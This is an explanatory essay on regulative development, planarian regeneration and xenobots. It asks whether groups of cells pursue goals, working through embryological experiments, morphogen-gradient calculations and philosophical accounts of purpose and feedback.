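# Regulative development, planarian regeneration and xenobots as evidence that groups of cells pursue goals

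## Which experiments are at issue, and what biology is needed to follow them?

Regulative development is development in which an embryo still forms a complete, normally proportioned body after someone has cut, combined or rearranged it. In the classic case, from the 1890s, the German embryologist Hans Driesch found that half of a very early sea urchin embryo could become a complete but smaller than usual larva. Similarly, a fragment of an adult planarian, a type of freshwater flatworm, can rebuild an entire worm even if the fragment has no brain, as *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* describes. Cells from the future skin of an early frog embryo, cultured on their own, form a ball that swims, which does not happen in the life of a frog.

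Some species' embryos do not recover like this. They show mosaic development, in which isolated parts form only what they would have formed in place, so half an embryo gives roughly half an animal. People, including many biologists, often describe the regulative cases in terms of purpose, saying that the cells are trying to build a larva or a worm. The dispute is over whether this describes a fact about the group of cells, which an experimenter could find and alter, or only summarises where the process ends up and adds nothing to a full list of the steps. The frog cells complicate the dispute because they do not form the normal body. If reaching the usual form counts as evidence of a goal, it is odd for reaching a new form to count as well, unless someone can say beforehand what the goal was.

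Philosophers of biology distinguish teleology, actually having a goal, from teleonomy, behaving as if one had a goal. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, use the heart as an example of harmless as-if language. "The heart is for pumping blood" is shorthand for a long account of muscle, nerves and fluid flow, and nobody who says it thinks the heart has intentions. They worry that people will come to take such shorthand literally. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* similarly defends calling the building of a body "behaviour", on the grounds that the metaphor is no worse than "pathways" and "genes for traits" in ordinary biology.

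Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University and the most prominent defender of goal talk, prefers not to draw this line. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, argues against scare quotes around words like "knows" because he sees no sharp boundary between the real and the as-if, only models that are more or less useful. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, add that a goal exists whenever the tools of goal-based science, such as control theory, let us predict and control a system well. This has the advantage of making it partly an empirical question whether a system has a goal. It also makes the answer depend on the predictor's skill, which Levin and Resnik explicitly accept. Bourrat and Barron complain that it is often unclear which sense Levin intends, and the complaint seems fair.

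Levin and colleagues speak of the collective intelligence of cells, meaning that a group of cells can solve anatomical problems that no single member could. Developmental biologists in the tradition of Lewis Wolpert explain the same facts by chemical signals between cells and by the forces with which tissues push, pull and fold. Some of the people who built xenobots, the moving structures made from frog embryo cells, reject describing them as cognitive. In *Biological Robots* (2022), by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Douglas Blackiston compares xenobots' motors to wind-up toys, and Sam Kriegman finds no sign that a xenobot as a whole steers by what it senses. Levin, a coauthor, takes a more open view in the same essay.

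In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) makes a separate, more radical proposal, suggesting that non-physical patterns help to shape living things. Levin says in Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) that this idea has drawn more pushback than any of Levin's earlier ones. The argument that groups of cells pursue goals does not depend on it. Levin and Resnik disclaim dualism and vitalism, and expect to find ordinary chemistry underlying every example.

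### How cells come to differ, and how they find their places

Nearly all the cells of a body carry the same genome as the fertilised egg, but they differ because they express different genes. A cell expresses a gene when it copies the gene into RNA and, usually, builds a protein from the copy. A cell differentiates when it becomes a particular type, such as muscle or skin. It tends to keep that type because some of its proteins switch other genes on and off, and the resulting pattern of expression can persist after the signal that started it has gone. Cutting an embryo in half therefore removes no genes from the cells in each half. What each cell can become depends on which genes it is expressing and which signals it receives from its neighbours.

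A body also needs its cell types in the right places. Most animals have three body axes (head to tail, back to belly, left to right), and biologists use the term positional information for the molecular differences that mark a cell's position along these axes. Much of it comes from morphogens, signalling molecules whose concentration determines what type a cell becomes. One group of cells releases the morphogen, and its concentration falls with distance. In Wolpert's standard illustration, the French flag, cells near the source turn blue, cells at intermediate concentrations turn white, and the rest turn red. Real tissues can be more complex. In the embryonic spinal cord and brain of vertebrates, one morphogen spreads from the back and another from the belly side, and *Dynamics of positional information in the vertebrate neural tube* counts 11 distinct zones of cells between the two sources.

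Patterns can also arise without such a map. *Color patterns as a model for connecting developmental mechanisms to phenotypic evolution* contrasts instruction by an outside cue with self-organisation, where the pattern comes from interactions among the cells. Alan Turing coined the word "morphogen" in 1952 with self-organisation in mind. He showed that two chemicals that react together and spread at different speeds can turn an almost uniform tissue into one with spots or stripes. The distinction matters in experiments that separate cells and mix them up, because this destroys most of an existing map but leaves the cells able to interact.

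Regeneration in an adult also requires a source of new cells. Stem cells keep dividing, and their descendants can differentiate. In planarians the dividing cells are called neoblasts, and they make up 25 to 30 per cent of the worm's cells, according to *An insight into planarian regeneration*. Some neoblasts are pluripotent, meaning they can give rise to every cell type in the body. After an injury, their descendants form a mound at the wound called the blastema, from which missing parts grow. But the presence of these cells does not determine whether a wound grows a head or a tail. *Muscle Cells Provide Instructions for Planarian Regeneration* distinguishes the potential for regeneration, meaning cells able to replace the lost ones, from the information that guides what they become. In planarians much of that information comes from tissue that has already differentiated, as *Muscle functions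 as a connective tissue and source of extracellular matrix* explains.

Some of what cells do in these experiments is closer to mechanics. Cell adhesion is the binding of proteins on one cell's surface to proteins on the next. It holds tissues together and can also arrange them, because cells that stick tightly to one another tend to gather in the middle of a mixed clump, while weakly sticking cells end up outside. Loose cells in a dish can round up into a ball for much the same reason that a drop of water does. Cilia are tiny hairs on the cell surface, and the motile kind beat to move fluid. Cells in the human airway use them to clear mucus, and the skin of a young tadpole has them too. The same beating that pushes fluid past a fixed tissue can make a small, free-floating ball of tissue swim.

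The last piece of biology needed is the voltage that every living cell maintains across its outer membrane. Some proteins pump ions (charged atoms) across the membrane, and others form channels that let particular ions leak back. This usually keeps the inside of the cell some tens of millivolts below the outside. Nerve cells signal by changing this voltage within milliseconds. Other cells change theirs too, though Levin puts the timescale in development at minutes or hours. Gap junctions are channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells, so a change of voltage in one cell can spread to the next. All of this is standard physiology, but Levin's further claim that patterns of voltage across a tissue hold information about what the tissue should build is contested.

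### Reliable, regulated and goal-directed outcomes

People arguing about these experiments often confuse three questions: whether an outcome is reliable, whether feedback regulates it, and whether it is a goal of the group. The French flag example is simple enough to show how much these questions differ.

Take a strip of cells 300 micrometres long, with a source of morphogen at its left end. If the morphogen spreads by diffusion and breaks down at a constant rate, its concentration falls off roughly as

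C(x) = C₀ e^(−x/λ)

where x is the distance from the source, C₀ is the concentration at the source, and λ is the distance over which the concentration drops to about 37 per cent. A boundary between two colours forms where the concentration crosses some threshold θ, which happens at x = λ ln(C₀/θ). With suitable thresholds the boundaries fall at 100 and 200 micrometres, and the strip produces a perfect flag every time. That is reliability: the same result from the same start. Now cut off the right half, and suppose that the gradient over the remainder stays as it was. The remaining 150 micrometres form a full blue stripe, half a white one and no red. The length of the strip appears nowhere in the formula for the boundaries, so the pattern has no way of adjusting to it. An embryologist would call this strip mosaic.

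Levin does not rest the case for goals on reliability of this sort, and says that development is more than the same outcome from the same beginning. The argument starts from recovery. But a strip that recovers is easy to design. Suppose that the cells at the left end hold the morphogen at C₀, that whichever cells find themselves at the right end hold it at zero, and that none of it breaks down in between. The concentration then falls in a straight line,

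C(x) = C₀ (1 − x/L)

where L is the length of the strip, and each boundary sits at a fixed fraction of L. Cut this strip in half, let the cells at the new right end start holding the concentration at zero, and a complete flag returns at half the size.

The strip restored the flag's proportions, but no part of it compared the flag with anything. The end cells hold their own local concentrations steady, and the proportions follow from diffusion. Regulating the flag by negative feedback would require something more specific. In negative feedback, a deviation from some value, the set point, causes a change that reduces the deviation, as when a thermostat turns on the heating because the room is colder than the temperature it is set to. In a tissue, the missing part of the pattern would itself set off the repair, and the repair would slow as the gap closed. The term "regulative development" refers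 to the recovery and leaves the mechanism open. Cutting an embryo and watching it recover cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, so an experimenter has to interfere with the suspected loop, for instance by changing the set point and seeing whether the tissue then builds to the new value.

Even if somebody finds such a loop, it is still open whether it amounts to a goal, and whose. Levin and Resnik count a household thermostat as a minimal agent, so on their view a tissue with a working feedback loop comes close to having a goal. Bourrat and Barron first ask whether the thing can maintain itself and reproduce when someone moves it around in its normal surroundings. Most tissues do badly on that test (a skin graft dies without a blood supply), and on Bourrat and Barron's account any goal belongs to the animal the tissue is part of. The goal could also belong to the single cells, each correcting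 its own chemistry, with the anatomy as a by-product.

Arguments that the goal belongs to the group usually start from what individual cells don't know. As *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* puts it, "No individual cell knows what a finger is", yet after an amputation a salamander's cells keep building until the right number of fingers is back. The paper credits this to the collective. The premise is surely true, but it isn't enough by itself to establish the conclusion, because the strip with the two fixed ends also restored its flag, though none of its cells knew what a flag was.

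## What must a group of cells do to count as pursuing a goal?

The strip of cells with two fixed ends recovered from a cut but apparently had no goal. Saying what it lacked requires a definition of a goal that doesn't presuppose a mind. The best-known attempt at such a definition came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

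*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour that depends on an error, the difference at each moment between a thing's current state and the final state that counts as its purpose. Its model case is a torpedo that seeks its target. The torpedo turns in response to the target's current position, which removes an old worry that teleology requires a future event, here the explosion, to cause a present one. Many machines, including clocks and guns, don't qualify. A clock's designer has a purpose, but its hands aren't heading for any final position. People use guns for purposes, but a gun works just as well when fired at random.

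Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need feedback, but they then count some quick movements as purposeful behaviour without it. Their example is a frog striking at a fly, whose strike may be too fast for its eyes to correct on the way. Much of the argument about embryos is over whether development is aimed once at the start, like the frog's strike, or corrected along the way, like the torpedo's course.

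A machine guided by feedback can also overcorrect, swinging past its target and then back even further. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouth. A fixed sequence of steps would not normally fail this way, so overshooting is some evidence of a feedback loop.

Heating a room shows why the error matters. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the room loses 100 watts for each degree above that. A heater that always gives out 2,000 watts will bring the room to 20 °C, whether it starts at 5 °C or 35 °C, because at 20 °C the loss equals the supply. If someone then opens a window and the loss doubles to 200 watts per degree, the room settles at 10 °C. With a 5,000-watt heater and a thermostat set to 20 °C, the room stays near 20 °C, because the heater now runs 80 per cent of the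 time instead of 40. Both heaters bring the room to the same temperature from different starts, but only the one with a thermostat compensates for the open window.

### The marble in the bowl

Later writers looked for marks of purpose in patterns of behaviour. In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff sought a single account of purpose that would cover people, organisms without intentions and machines. In 1953, Richard Braithwaite stressed plasticity, the ability to reach one end by many routes. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wrote of "directively organised" systems, added persistence, meaning that the system adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to push it off course. His example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent. When it drifts, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it.

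A marble in a bowl also has both properties. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it returns there after a nudge. Nagel conceded that if these properties were enough, nearly every process would have a goal and the concept would be useless.

To exclude cases like a marble in a bowl, Nagel required that some of the variables be independent. The marble's position, together with gravity and the shape of the bowl, determines the push it gets. No law of nature ties the kidneys' activity to the water content of the blood in that way; the two are linked only by how the animal is built. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* examines six versions of this idea and finds fault with each. For example, two independent variables govern a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature, and two independent forces restore a pendulum with a magnet under its steel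 bob, but neither pendulum has a goal.

In Nagel's last version, the balance must come from the system's own structure. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, the engine can run at any speed regardless of what the arms are doing. But Bedau replies that a bowl is also a structure, and the marble no longer comes back if the bowl is smashed.

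Bedau concludes that no amount of complexity makes behaviour goal-directed. The behaviour must also be good for something that can be better or worse off. A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl has no goal, but if the same marble and bowl were an animal's organ of balance, they would plainly serve one. This seems right about organs. It helps less with tissue in a dish, because whether anything is good for a ball of frog skin is at least as hard to settle as whether the ball has a goal.

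An engineer can adjust a steam engine's governor to hold a different speed without changing the boiler or pistons. In a bowl, the same surface determines where an object comes to rest and pushes it there. The difference is one of degree, since tilting the bowl also moves the resting place, but experimenters can look for this difference in a tissue.

McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, places the source of an entity's direction outside it. The entity is partly free to wander under local influences and partly directed by a larger field around it, and persistence and plasticity appear when the two are in balance. A cell crawling up a chemical gradient would be an example. Each time it strays, the gradient is still there to turn it back. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, accordingly reject any strict division between internal and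 external purposes, or between living and nonliving things that have them.

The idea that a larger field directs whatever has the goal fits development rather well, since a morphogen gradient is much larger than the cells that respond to it. But the idea is awkward for collective goals, because the single cell would have the goal while the tissue supplied the field. For the tissue to have a goal of its own, something larger would presumably have to direct it.

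### Missing, multiple and borrowed goals

In 1959, Israel Scheffler raised a different objection to the idea that purpose requires signals from a goal: the goal may not exist. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The obvious solution is to locate the goal in a present state of the system, such as the setting on a thermostat's dial. The dial stays at 20 °C even if open windows keep the room from ever reaching that temperature.

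Okasha thinks an inner state of this kind, which represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour, is the best hope for treating goal-directedness as a real category in nature. What that state would be in an embryo is harder to say. Okasha supposes it would have to include the genome, but notes that whether genes represent a body is controversial. Levin's voltage patterns would be another candidate.

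Even when a system reaches an end state, its behaviour usually fits several goals. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright took their goal to be constant light, and pointed out that one can check this with artificial lamps. The plankton benefit from something else that normally goes with the light. Wright thought it was oxygen, and Okasha suggests it is more likely to be something like safety from predators. Researchers can apply the same method to tissues by separating two candidate goals that normally coincide and seeing which one the cells follow.

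The psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses a stricter test on rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing anyway, Dickinson counts the pressing as habit, because goal-directed pressing has to be sensitive to whether the rat still wants the food. An embryologist can't make a gut unattractive to a sea urchin embryo, but can look for an intervention that changes what the embryo builds and leaves its ability to build intact.

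As the clock illustrates, we also risk crediting a thing with its designer's purpose. This risk applies to any structure that a scientist has carved into shape. Even the thermostat's goal is arguably the householder's, since a householder chose the 20 °C. But the thermostat goes on holding 20 °C after the householder has moved out, and an unattended gun does nothing comparable. Who chose the value is a separate question from what does the correcting, and an experiment on the device can reveal only the correcting.

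There may be no real category of goal pursuit to define. Okasha points out that a tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its stream by quite different mechanisms, and that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes 2012) quotes at length a 1961 passage in which Nagel raised similar doubts. Before Newton, people took even falling bodies and rising smoke to be goal-directed, and better physics led them to drop the idea. The same could happen with embryos, but a full account of the mechanism wouldn't be enough to bring that about. A complete wiring diagram of a thermostat doesn't remove its feedback loop, and the same would hold for an embryo unless the full account turned out to contain no comparison with a target.

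### Does a goal need a history?

Wright's own theory of purpose was historical. Roughly, a thing has a purpose if it is there because of what it tends to bring about. Later philosophers usually explain this through natural selection. On this view, hearts are for pumping because animals have hearts today as a result of their ancestors' hearts pumping. The biologist Ernst Mayr had a related view, in which an evolved programme, mainly in the DNA, guides a process to an endpoint. Nagel objected that evolution has also programmed the knee jerk, which lacks the persistence of a goal-directed process. Okasha considers the genetic programme a metaphor at best, because genes respond constantly to the conditions around them.

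On this view, a marble in a bowl has no goal because it has no history of selection. For the same reason, an entirely new living structure has no purpose. A swimming ball of frog skin did not descend from other swimming balls. Its cilia have a function, assuming that they helped earlier tadpoles survive, but its swimming has none, however well it might steer. The half embryo of a sea urchin is harder to classify. Its ancestors may have survived damage at the same stage and passed on the ability to recover, or the recovery may be a by-product of how normal embryos develop.

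If goals are defined by feedback, a system's origin seems irrelevant to whether it has one. A target-seeking torpedo that came together by accident would still chase ships. Levin holds that neither a thing's origin nor its composition settles how much agency it has. Abramson and Levin (2021) apply this view to xenobots and other new constructs in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*. They argue that placing a construct on the 1943 scale, which runs from passive movement up to several orders of prediction, requires experiments on its behaviour because its anatomy and ancestry are not enough.

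The plankton example suggests that the two views can be compatible. Selection favoured the movement for one reason, and the movement tracks something else. Similarly, someone can accept that a xenobot as a whole has no function and still ask whether it pursues anything. But without a history or a designer to refer to, it is hard to tell on the feedback view when a system has the wrong goal. Suppose a faulty sensor makes a thermostat hold the room at 17 °C when the dial is set to 20 °C. Judging by its behaviour, the goal is 17 °C. Bedau raises this difficulty for defective systems in general.

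### Levin's version

Levin applies the cybernetic definition to anatomy. The goal, or set point, is the target morphology, the anatomy at which growth and remodelling normally stop. Distance from the goal appears as stress in the system as a whole. Levin's practical criterion for simple feedback systems is that an experimenter who knows how to rewrite the set point can change the outcome without knowing how the system will get there. A clock doesn't meet this criterion, because changing what it does requires altering its mechanism. Whether any tissue stores such a target, or only settles into a form, is a separate question.

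Levin defines intelligence as how competently a system moves through a space of possible states toward its goal, the preferred states, without getting stuck. The space need not be physical. For a regenerating limb, it is the set of shapes the limb could have. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, take their motto from William James: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it."

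One example is planarians kept in water containing barium, which blocks the channels that let potassium ions through cell membranes. The worms' heads degenerate, but the remaining tails, still in the barium, grow new heads that tolerate it. Only a handful of genes are expressed differently in the new heads than in the old. Planarians don't encounter barium in the wild, so they are unlikely to have evolved a specific response to it, and their cells don't turn over fast enough for random variation and selection among them to produce one.

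Fields and Levin say that nobody yet knows how the worms do it. They suggest that the cells may treat barium as a familiar problem, such as overexcitation. If so, the "variable means" would be an old response that happens to work here, which is a lesser achievement than working out a new one.

Levin and Fields let the observer choose the space that the cells are said to navigate. This is reasonable for generating hypotheses, but it weakens their use of the definition, because an observer who picks the space after seeing the result can find a goal in anything. Even a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would count as competently navigating a space of positions. The experimenter therefore has to name the end state beforehand.

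### The five tests

These arguments give five tests. Plasticity provides the first two, reaching the same end from varied starts and finding different means when needed. The constant heater passed only the first, since it reached 20 °C from any start but could not compensate for the window. The third test, dependence on error, comes from Rosenblueth and colleagues. The fourth, suggested by the dried-up stream, the rats and Levin's set points, is whether there is a target that can be changed separately. The fifth, which the clock and McShea's fields make necessary, is whether the goal belongs to the group rather than to a designer or the single cells.

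| Test | What would pass | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same end from varied starts | After several kinds of cut or rearrangement, the group reaches the anatomy that the experimenter named beforehand | Each altered start gives a correspondingly altered result |
| Different means when needed | With the usual route blocked, the group reaches the same anatomy through other cell movements, cell types or genes | Blocking the usual route leaves the anatomy incomplete |
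| Dependence on error | Correction grows or shrinks with the gap, and a false signal of a gap sets it off | The same steps run whether or not anything is missing |
| A target that can be changed separately | After a specific change, the group builds a different anatomy and restores it after damage, using the same machinery | The anatomy changes only if the experimenter alters the building machinery or holds the new form in place |
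| A goal that belongs to the group | Cells whose own local conditions are normal keep changing until some property of the whole, such as its proportions, is right | Each cell corrects only its own state, or an outside mould or cue supplies the form |

The tests don't carry equal weight. Reaching the same end from varied starts is weak evidence of a goal, since even the marble does it. A group that passed the tests of error, target and ownership would have a goal in the cybernetic sense, even if it were as limited as a thermostat. Levin's definition of intelligence adds the test of reaching the same end by different means, but passing it reveals little about how the group does so. Portia spiders, for example, take long detours to reach their prey and look as though they have planned the route, but Okasha cites experiments in which they turned out to follow a simple rule about horizontal lines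 in their view.

A thermostat brings a room to 20 °C from above or below, if we allow the room to cool by itself. It does badly at reaching that temperature by different means, because it has no other way to heat the room if the heater breaks, whereas a body short of water in the blood can adjust both its kidneys and its muscles. The thermostat's behaviour clearly depends on error, because a lamp held next to the sensor keeps the heater off while the room goes cold. Anyone can change the target separately by turning the dial. The whole loop makes the correction, since neither the sensor nor the heater could hold the temperature alone, although Bedau would add that the benefit goes to the people in the house.

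The marble reaches the bottom from any side of the bowl, but if a ridge is in its way, it stays behind the ridge because getting past would mean first moving uphill. Whether its movement depends on error is less clear. In a smooth bowl, the push grows with distance from the bottom, so the marble meets this criterion on a loose reading, but it has no sensor that could receive a false signal. The shape of the bowl is both the target and the source of the push. No group is correcting anything on its own behalf, unless the bowl is part of an animal like the one Bedau imagines.

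Driesch's half embryos of the sea urchin pass the test of varied starts, at least for one cut at one early stage. Some of their cells make parts of the larva that they would not otherwise have made. That looks like a change of means, though the evidence would be stronger if an experimenter had blocked the usual route and the embryo had found another. The cut provides very little evidence on the other three tests.

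Suppose the embryo works like the strip with two fixed ends. Cells at one end hold the morphogen at a concentration of 3, cells at the other end hold it at 0, and cells turn blue above 2 and red below 1. The boundaries then lie at one third and two thirds of the strip's length, however long it is. If the first end instead holds the concentration at 4, the boundaries move to one half and three quarters, and a strip cut after that restores the new proportions. So the strip has something very like a target that can be changed separately.

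The embryo still fails on error. If the cells in the middle respond differently to the morphogen, so that the white stripe comes out too narrow, the end cells go on holding their concentrations at 4 and 0. An embryo that pursued its proportions would widen the stripe again, even with nothing wrong at the ends. The embryo also fails on ownership, because the only values that any cells actively maintain are the concentrations at the two ends.

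## How can part of an embryo become a whole animal?

In 1888, the German anatomist Wilhelm Roux published an experiment suggesting that part of an embryo can't become a whole animal. He waited until a fertilised frog egg had divided into two cells, killed one of them with a hot needle and left the dead cell in place. The surviving cell went on dividing and formed half an embryo.

This fitted a theory that Roux shared with the zoologist August Weismann. They thought that the nucleus of an egg holds a structure with a piece for every part of the body, and that each cell division gives different pieces to the two daughter cells. A cell would become muscle because it had only the muscle piece left. Regeneration was awkward for this theory, because a newt that regrows a leg must still have the pieces for a leg. Weismann therefore supposed that some cells carry a reserve set.

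Driesch expected to confirm Roux's result in sea urchins. According to Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, Driesch put about a hundred two-cell embryos in a small glass tube and shook it hard for five minutes, which separated only about ten cells. He repeated this until he had about fifty separated cells, thirty of which survived the first divisions.

At first, Driesch's results with sea urchins matched Roux's with frogs. By the time a whole embryo would have had sixteen cells, an isolated cell had produced eight, in exactly half the normal arrangement, and they formed an open hemisphere. On the first evening, when the hemisphere had about 200 cells, its rim began to bend inward. By the next morning it had closed into a small hollow ball and was swimming. Driesch still expected half a gut to form, but he got a complete gut and then a complete pluteus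 (the sea urchin's larva), smaller than usual. The existing cells had rearranged themselves and taken on different roles, without any new tissue budding from a wound.

Single cells from the four-cell stage could also form whole larvae, and so could three of the four cells together. In another experiment, Driesch pressed eggs between glass plates, so that the first eight cells lay side by side in one flat layer instead of in two rings of four. When he released them, they divided into two layers of eight. The nuclei now had different neighbours from usual, yet the larvae were normal. If cell division gave different instructions to different nuclei, rearranging them should have produced badly disordered larvae.

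### Why the frog and the sea urchin disagreed

According to Kearl, Roux replied that shaking had injured the cells, and that each cell carries a plan for the whole organism so that it can heal. This saved his theory, but if every cell has the whole plan, distributing different parts of it among cells no longer explains why they differ.

The dead cell greatly affected the outcome. In 1910, Jesse McClendon separated living frog cells instead of killing one in place, and obtained Driesch's result. Thomas Hunt Morgan had already found that, with the dead cell still attached, the surviving cell formed half an embryo if he left it undisturbed but could form a whole one if he turned it over. Turning a frog egg lets its contents slide into a new arrangement. So the surviving cell apparently has to reorganise its contents into a small whole, and a dead neighbour tends to prevent this. A sea urchin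 cell reorganises without help, so Kearl's conclusion that frogs and sea urchins don't differ in any relevant way seems slightly too simple.

Orlov, Timoshina and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized protocols for generating half-sized embryos from separated first two blastomeres*, repeated the separation in both sea urchins and frogs. Their sea urchin method yields thousands of half-sized embryos at a time. These start out as open cups, much as Driesch described. On a flat surface, the separated frog cells divide in a single plane and usually develop abnormally or die, so the researchers grow them in rounded wells that imitate the membrane around a normal egg. The surviving half-sized frog embryos have the right proportions, even in their gene activity. A gene that marks the future brain and spinal cord is active in a correspondingly smaller area.

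### Driesch's argument against machines

Driesch went beyond rejecting Roux's view and described tissues like the early sea urchin embryo as harmonious-equipotential systems, in which any cell can form any part and the parts always come out in proportion. He said that what a cell becomes depends on the size of the piece it is in, its position in that piece, and a constant factor E that contains the proportions of the normal body.

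Driesch argued that E could not be a machine, by which he meant a specific three-dimensional arrangement of physical and chemical parts. If it were, every piece of embryo that can form a whole larva would have to contain the whole machine. That would include a piece of the same size taken slightly to one side, as well as larger and smaller pieces. Because these pieces overlap, a cell near the middle would have to be the left end of one machine, the right end of another and the centre of a third. Driesch argued that no machine stays the same when someone removes or shuffles its parts at will. He concluded that E was a real but non-physical agent, and named it entelechy, after Aristotle's word for what has its end within itself.

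The argument assumes that each part of a machine has one fixed job. But Driesch's own experiments with glass plates implied that every nucleus has the same contents. If so, each cell keeps all the instructions when the embryo is cut, and only the signals that cells receive have to change for part of the embryo to become a whole animal.

Wolpert made this alternative explicit in 1969 with the idea of positional information, and *Embryonic scaling* (Timoshina and Zaraisky, 2026) traces the modern study of morphogen gradients partly to him. A cell from the middle of an embryo may end up at the edge of a fragment. If the gradient re-forms across the fragment, that cell is exposed to a new concentration and takes on a new fate. The cell only has to be able to respond to many concentrations, rather than be a component of many machines at once.

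Driesch considered a signal that spreads inward from the cut ends and fades with distance. He rejected it because two independent signals of this kind would make structures of normal size at both ends and leave nothing in the middle. This is a good objection to the most common kind of gradient, but it doesn't rule out gradients in general, since a strip that holds its two ends at fixed concentrations keeps its proportions at any length.

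### Why proportions are hard to keep

The strip of cells with an exponential gradient lost its red stripe when someone cut it in half. To see what would have saved the stripe, take a body 100 units long with the same kind of gradient, starting at the head:

C(x) = C₀ e^(−x/λ)

If λ is 33.3 and cells change fate where the concentration has fallen to 37 and 14 per cent of C₀, the borders lie at 33.3 and 66.7 and divide the body into three equal regions.

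If the body shrinks to 50 and λ stays the same, the first border falls two thirds of the way along and the third region is lost, as the red stripe was. Weakening the source doesn't help. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two threshold concentrations, the distance between the borders is

λ ln(θ₁/θ₂)

and C₀ has dropped out. A weaker source moves both borders towards the head, but the middle region keeps its full length of 33.3, or two thirds of the shortened body.

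If the thresholds stay fixed, only a change in λ can restore the proportions. With λ at 25, the borders lie at 25 and 50, so the first region takes up half the body and the third region is still missing. With λ at 16.7, half its original value, the borders return to one third and two thirds of the body's length.

For a morphogen that diffuses and breaks down at a constant rate, λ = √(D/k), where D measures how fast it diffuses and k how fast it breaks down. λ halves if the morphogen breaks down four times as fast or diffuses a quarter as fast, but cutting the tissue does not by itself change either rate. *Scale invariance of BMP signaling gradients in zebrafish* likewise notes that the physical processes thought to form patterns in embryos would not by themselves produce patterns that scale.

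So something must link the gradient to body size. Timoshina and Zaraisky describe a mathematical proof that, in a closed system of reacting and diffusing chemicals, at least one component must vary with size for the pattern to scale. This requirement doesn't apply to the strip with fixed ends, because the strip isn't a closed system. But holding the far end at a fixed concentration is difficult in a real tissue, where the morphogen keeps diffusing and breaking down while the tissue grows.

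Embryos also face this problem outside the laboratory. Timoshina and Zaraisky report that embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, can differ by up to 38 per cent in diameter within a single clutch, more than a twofold difference in volume, and still produce normally proportioned tadpoles. Natural selection could therefore have favoured an ability to cope with differences in egg size, and the ability to recover from an embryologist's cut might be a by-product. In armadillos, one early embryo regularly splits to produce four identical young.

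### Where regulation stops

Driesch's argument also depended on the claim that a piece from anywhere in the embryo could form a whole animal if it was above some minimum size. But the first two divisions of a sea urchin egg run from top to bottom, so each cell he isolated contained part of both. In the 1930s, the Swedish biologist Sven Hörstadius cut embryos into upper and lower halves. The upper half typically formed a hollow ball covered in cilia, with no gut, and the lower half often formed a misshapen larva with too much gut. When Hörstadius added the four small cells from the bottom of another embryo to an upper half, it could form a complete larva. The upper cells were already able to make a gut but had lacked the signal to do so.

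Hans Spemann found a similar limit in newts. In 1903, he divided early embryos in two by tying a loop of baby's hair around them. If only one half contained the future back, that half became a well-proportioned embryo half the usual size. The other became what Spemann called a belly-piece, a lump of belly tissue without a nervous system or anything like a spine. The crucial region on the back side is now called the organizer. When Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted it into a second embryo in 1924, they got conjoined twins, as De Robertis (2006) recounts in *Spemann's organizer and self-regulation in amphibian embryos*.

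Some eggs rarely recover when part of them is cut away. If the two cells of an early embryo of a comb jelly, a transparent sea animal, are separated, each forms a half-larva. Driesch and Morgan cut material from one side of an undivided comb jelly egg, leaving the nucleus untouched, and got the same defects. Henry Crampton removed a lobe with no nucleus from a mollusc's egg, and the larvae lacked one particular tissue. These embryos are called mosaic because different parts of the egg's contents already lead to different organs. Roux was right that some eggs have their parts laid out in advance, but he was wrong to think the layout was in the nucleus.

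### How a frog embryo replaces its belly

The best-understood case of recovery is the frog version of Spemann's experiment. The main signals are bone morphogenetic proteins (BMPs), whose activity in the early embryo is high on the belly side and low on the back. In the outer layer of cells, high activity leads to skin and low activity to brain and spinal cord. The organizer keeps activity low on the back by secreting Chordin, a protein that binds BMPs and stops them from reaching their receptors.

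Oddly, the organizer also makes a BMP-like protein, called ADMP, which promotes belly tissue. Reversade and De Robertis (2005), in *Regulation of ADMP and BMP2/4/7 at Opposite Embryonic Poles*, found that cells make more BMP4, one of the belly signals, when BMP activity is high and more ADMP when it is low, which they compare to a seesaw.

If someone cuts the embryo into a back half and a belly half while it is still a hollow ball of cells, the back half loses its main source of BMP. BMP activity drops, and the organizer makes more ADMP. Close to the organizer, Chordin keeps ADMP inactive, and nervous tissue forms as usual. Farther away, an enzyme cuts up Chordin and frees ADMP, which raises BMP activity and leads the cells to form skin. The higher BMP activity also makes the BMP4 gene more active and the ADMP gene less active. The half embryo regains a belly side, made from cells that would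 otherwise have formed something else.

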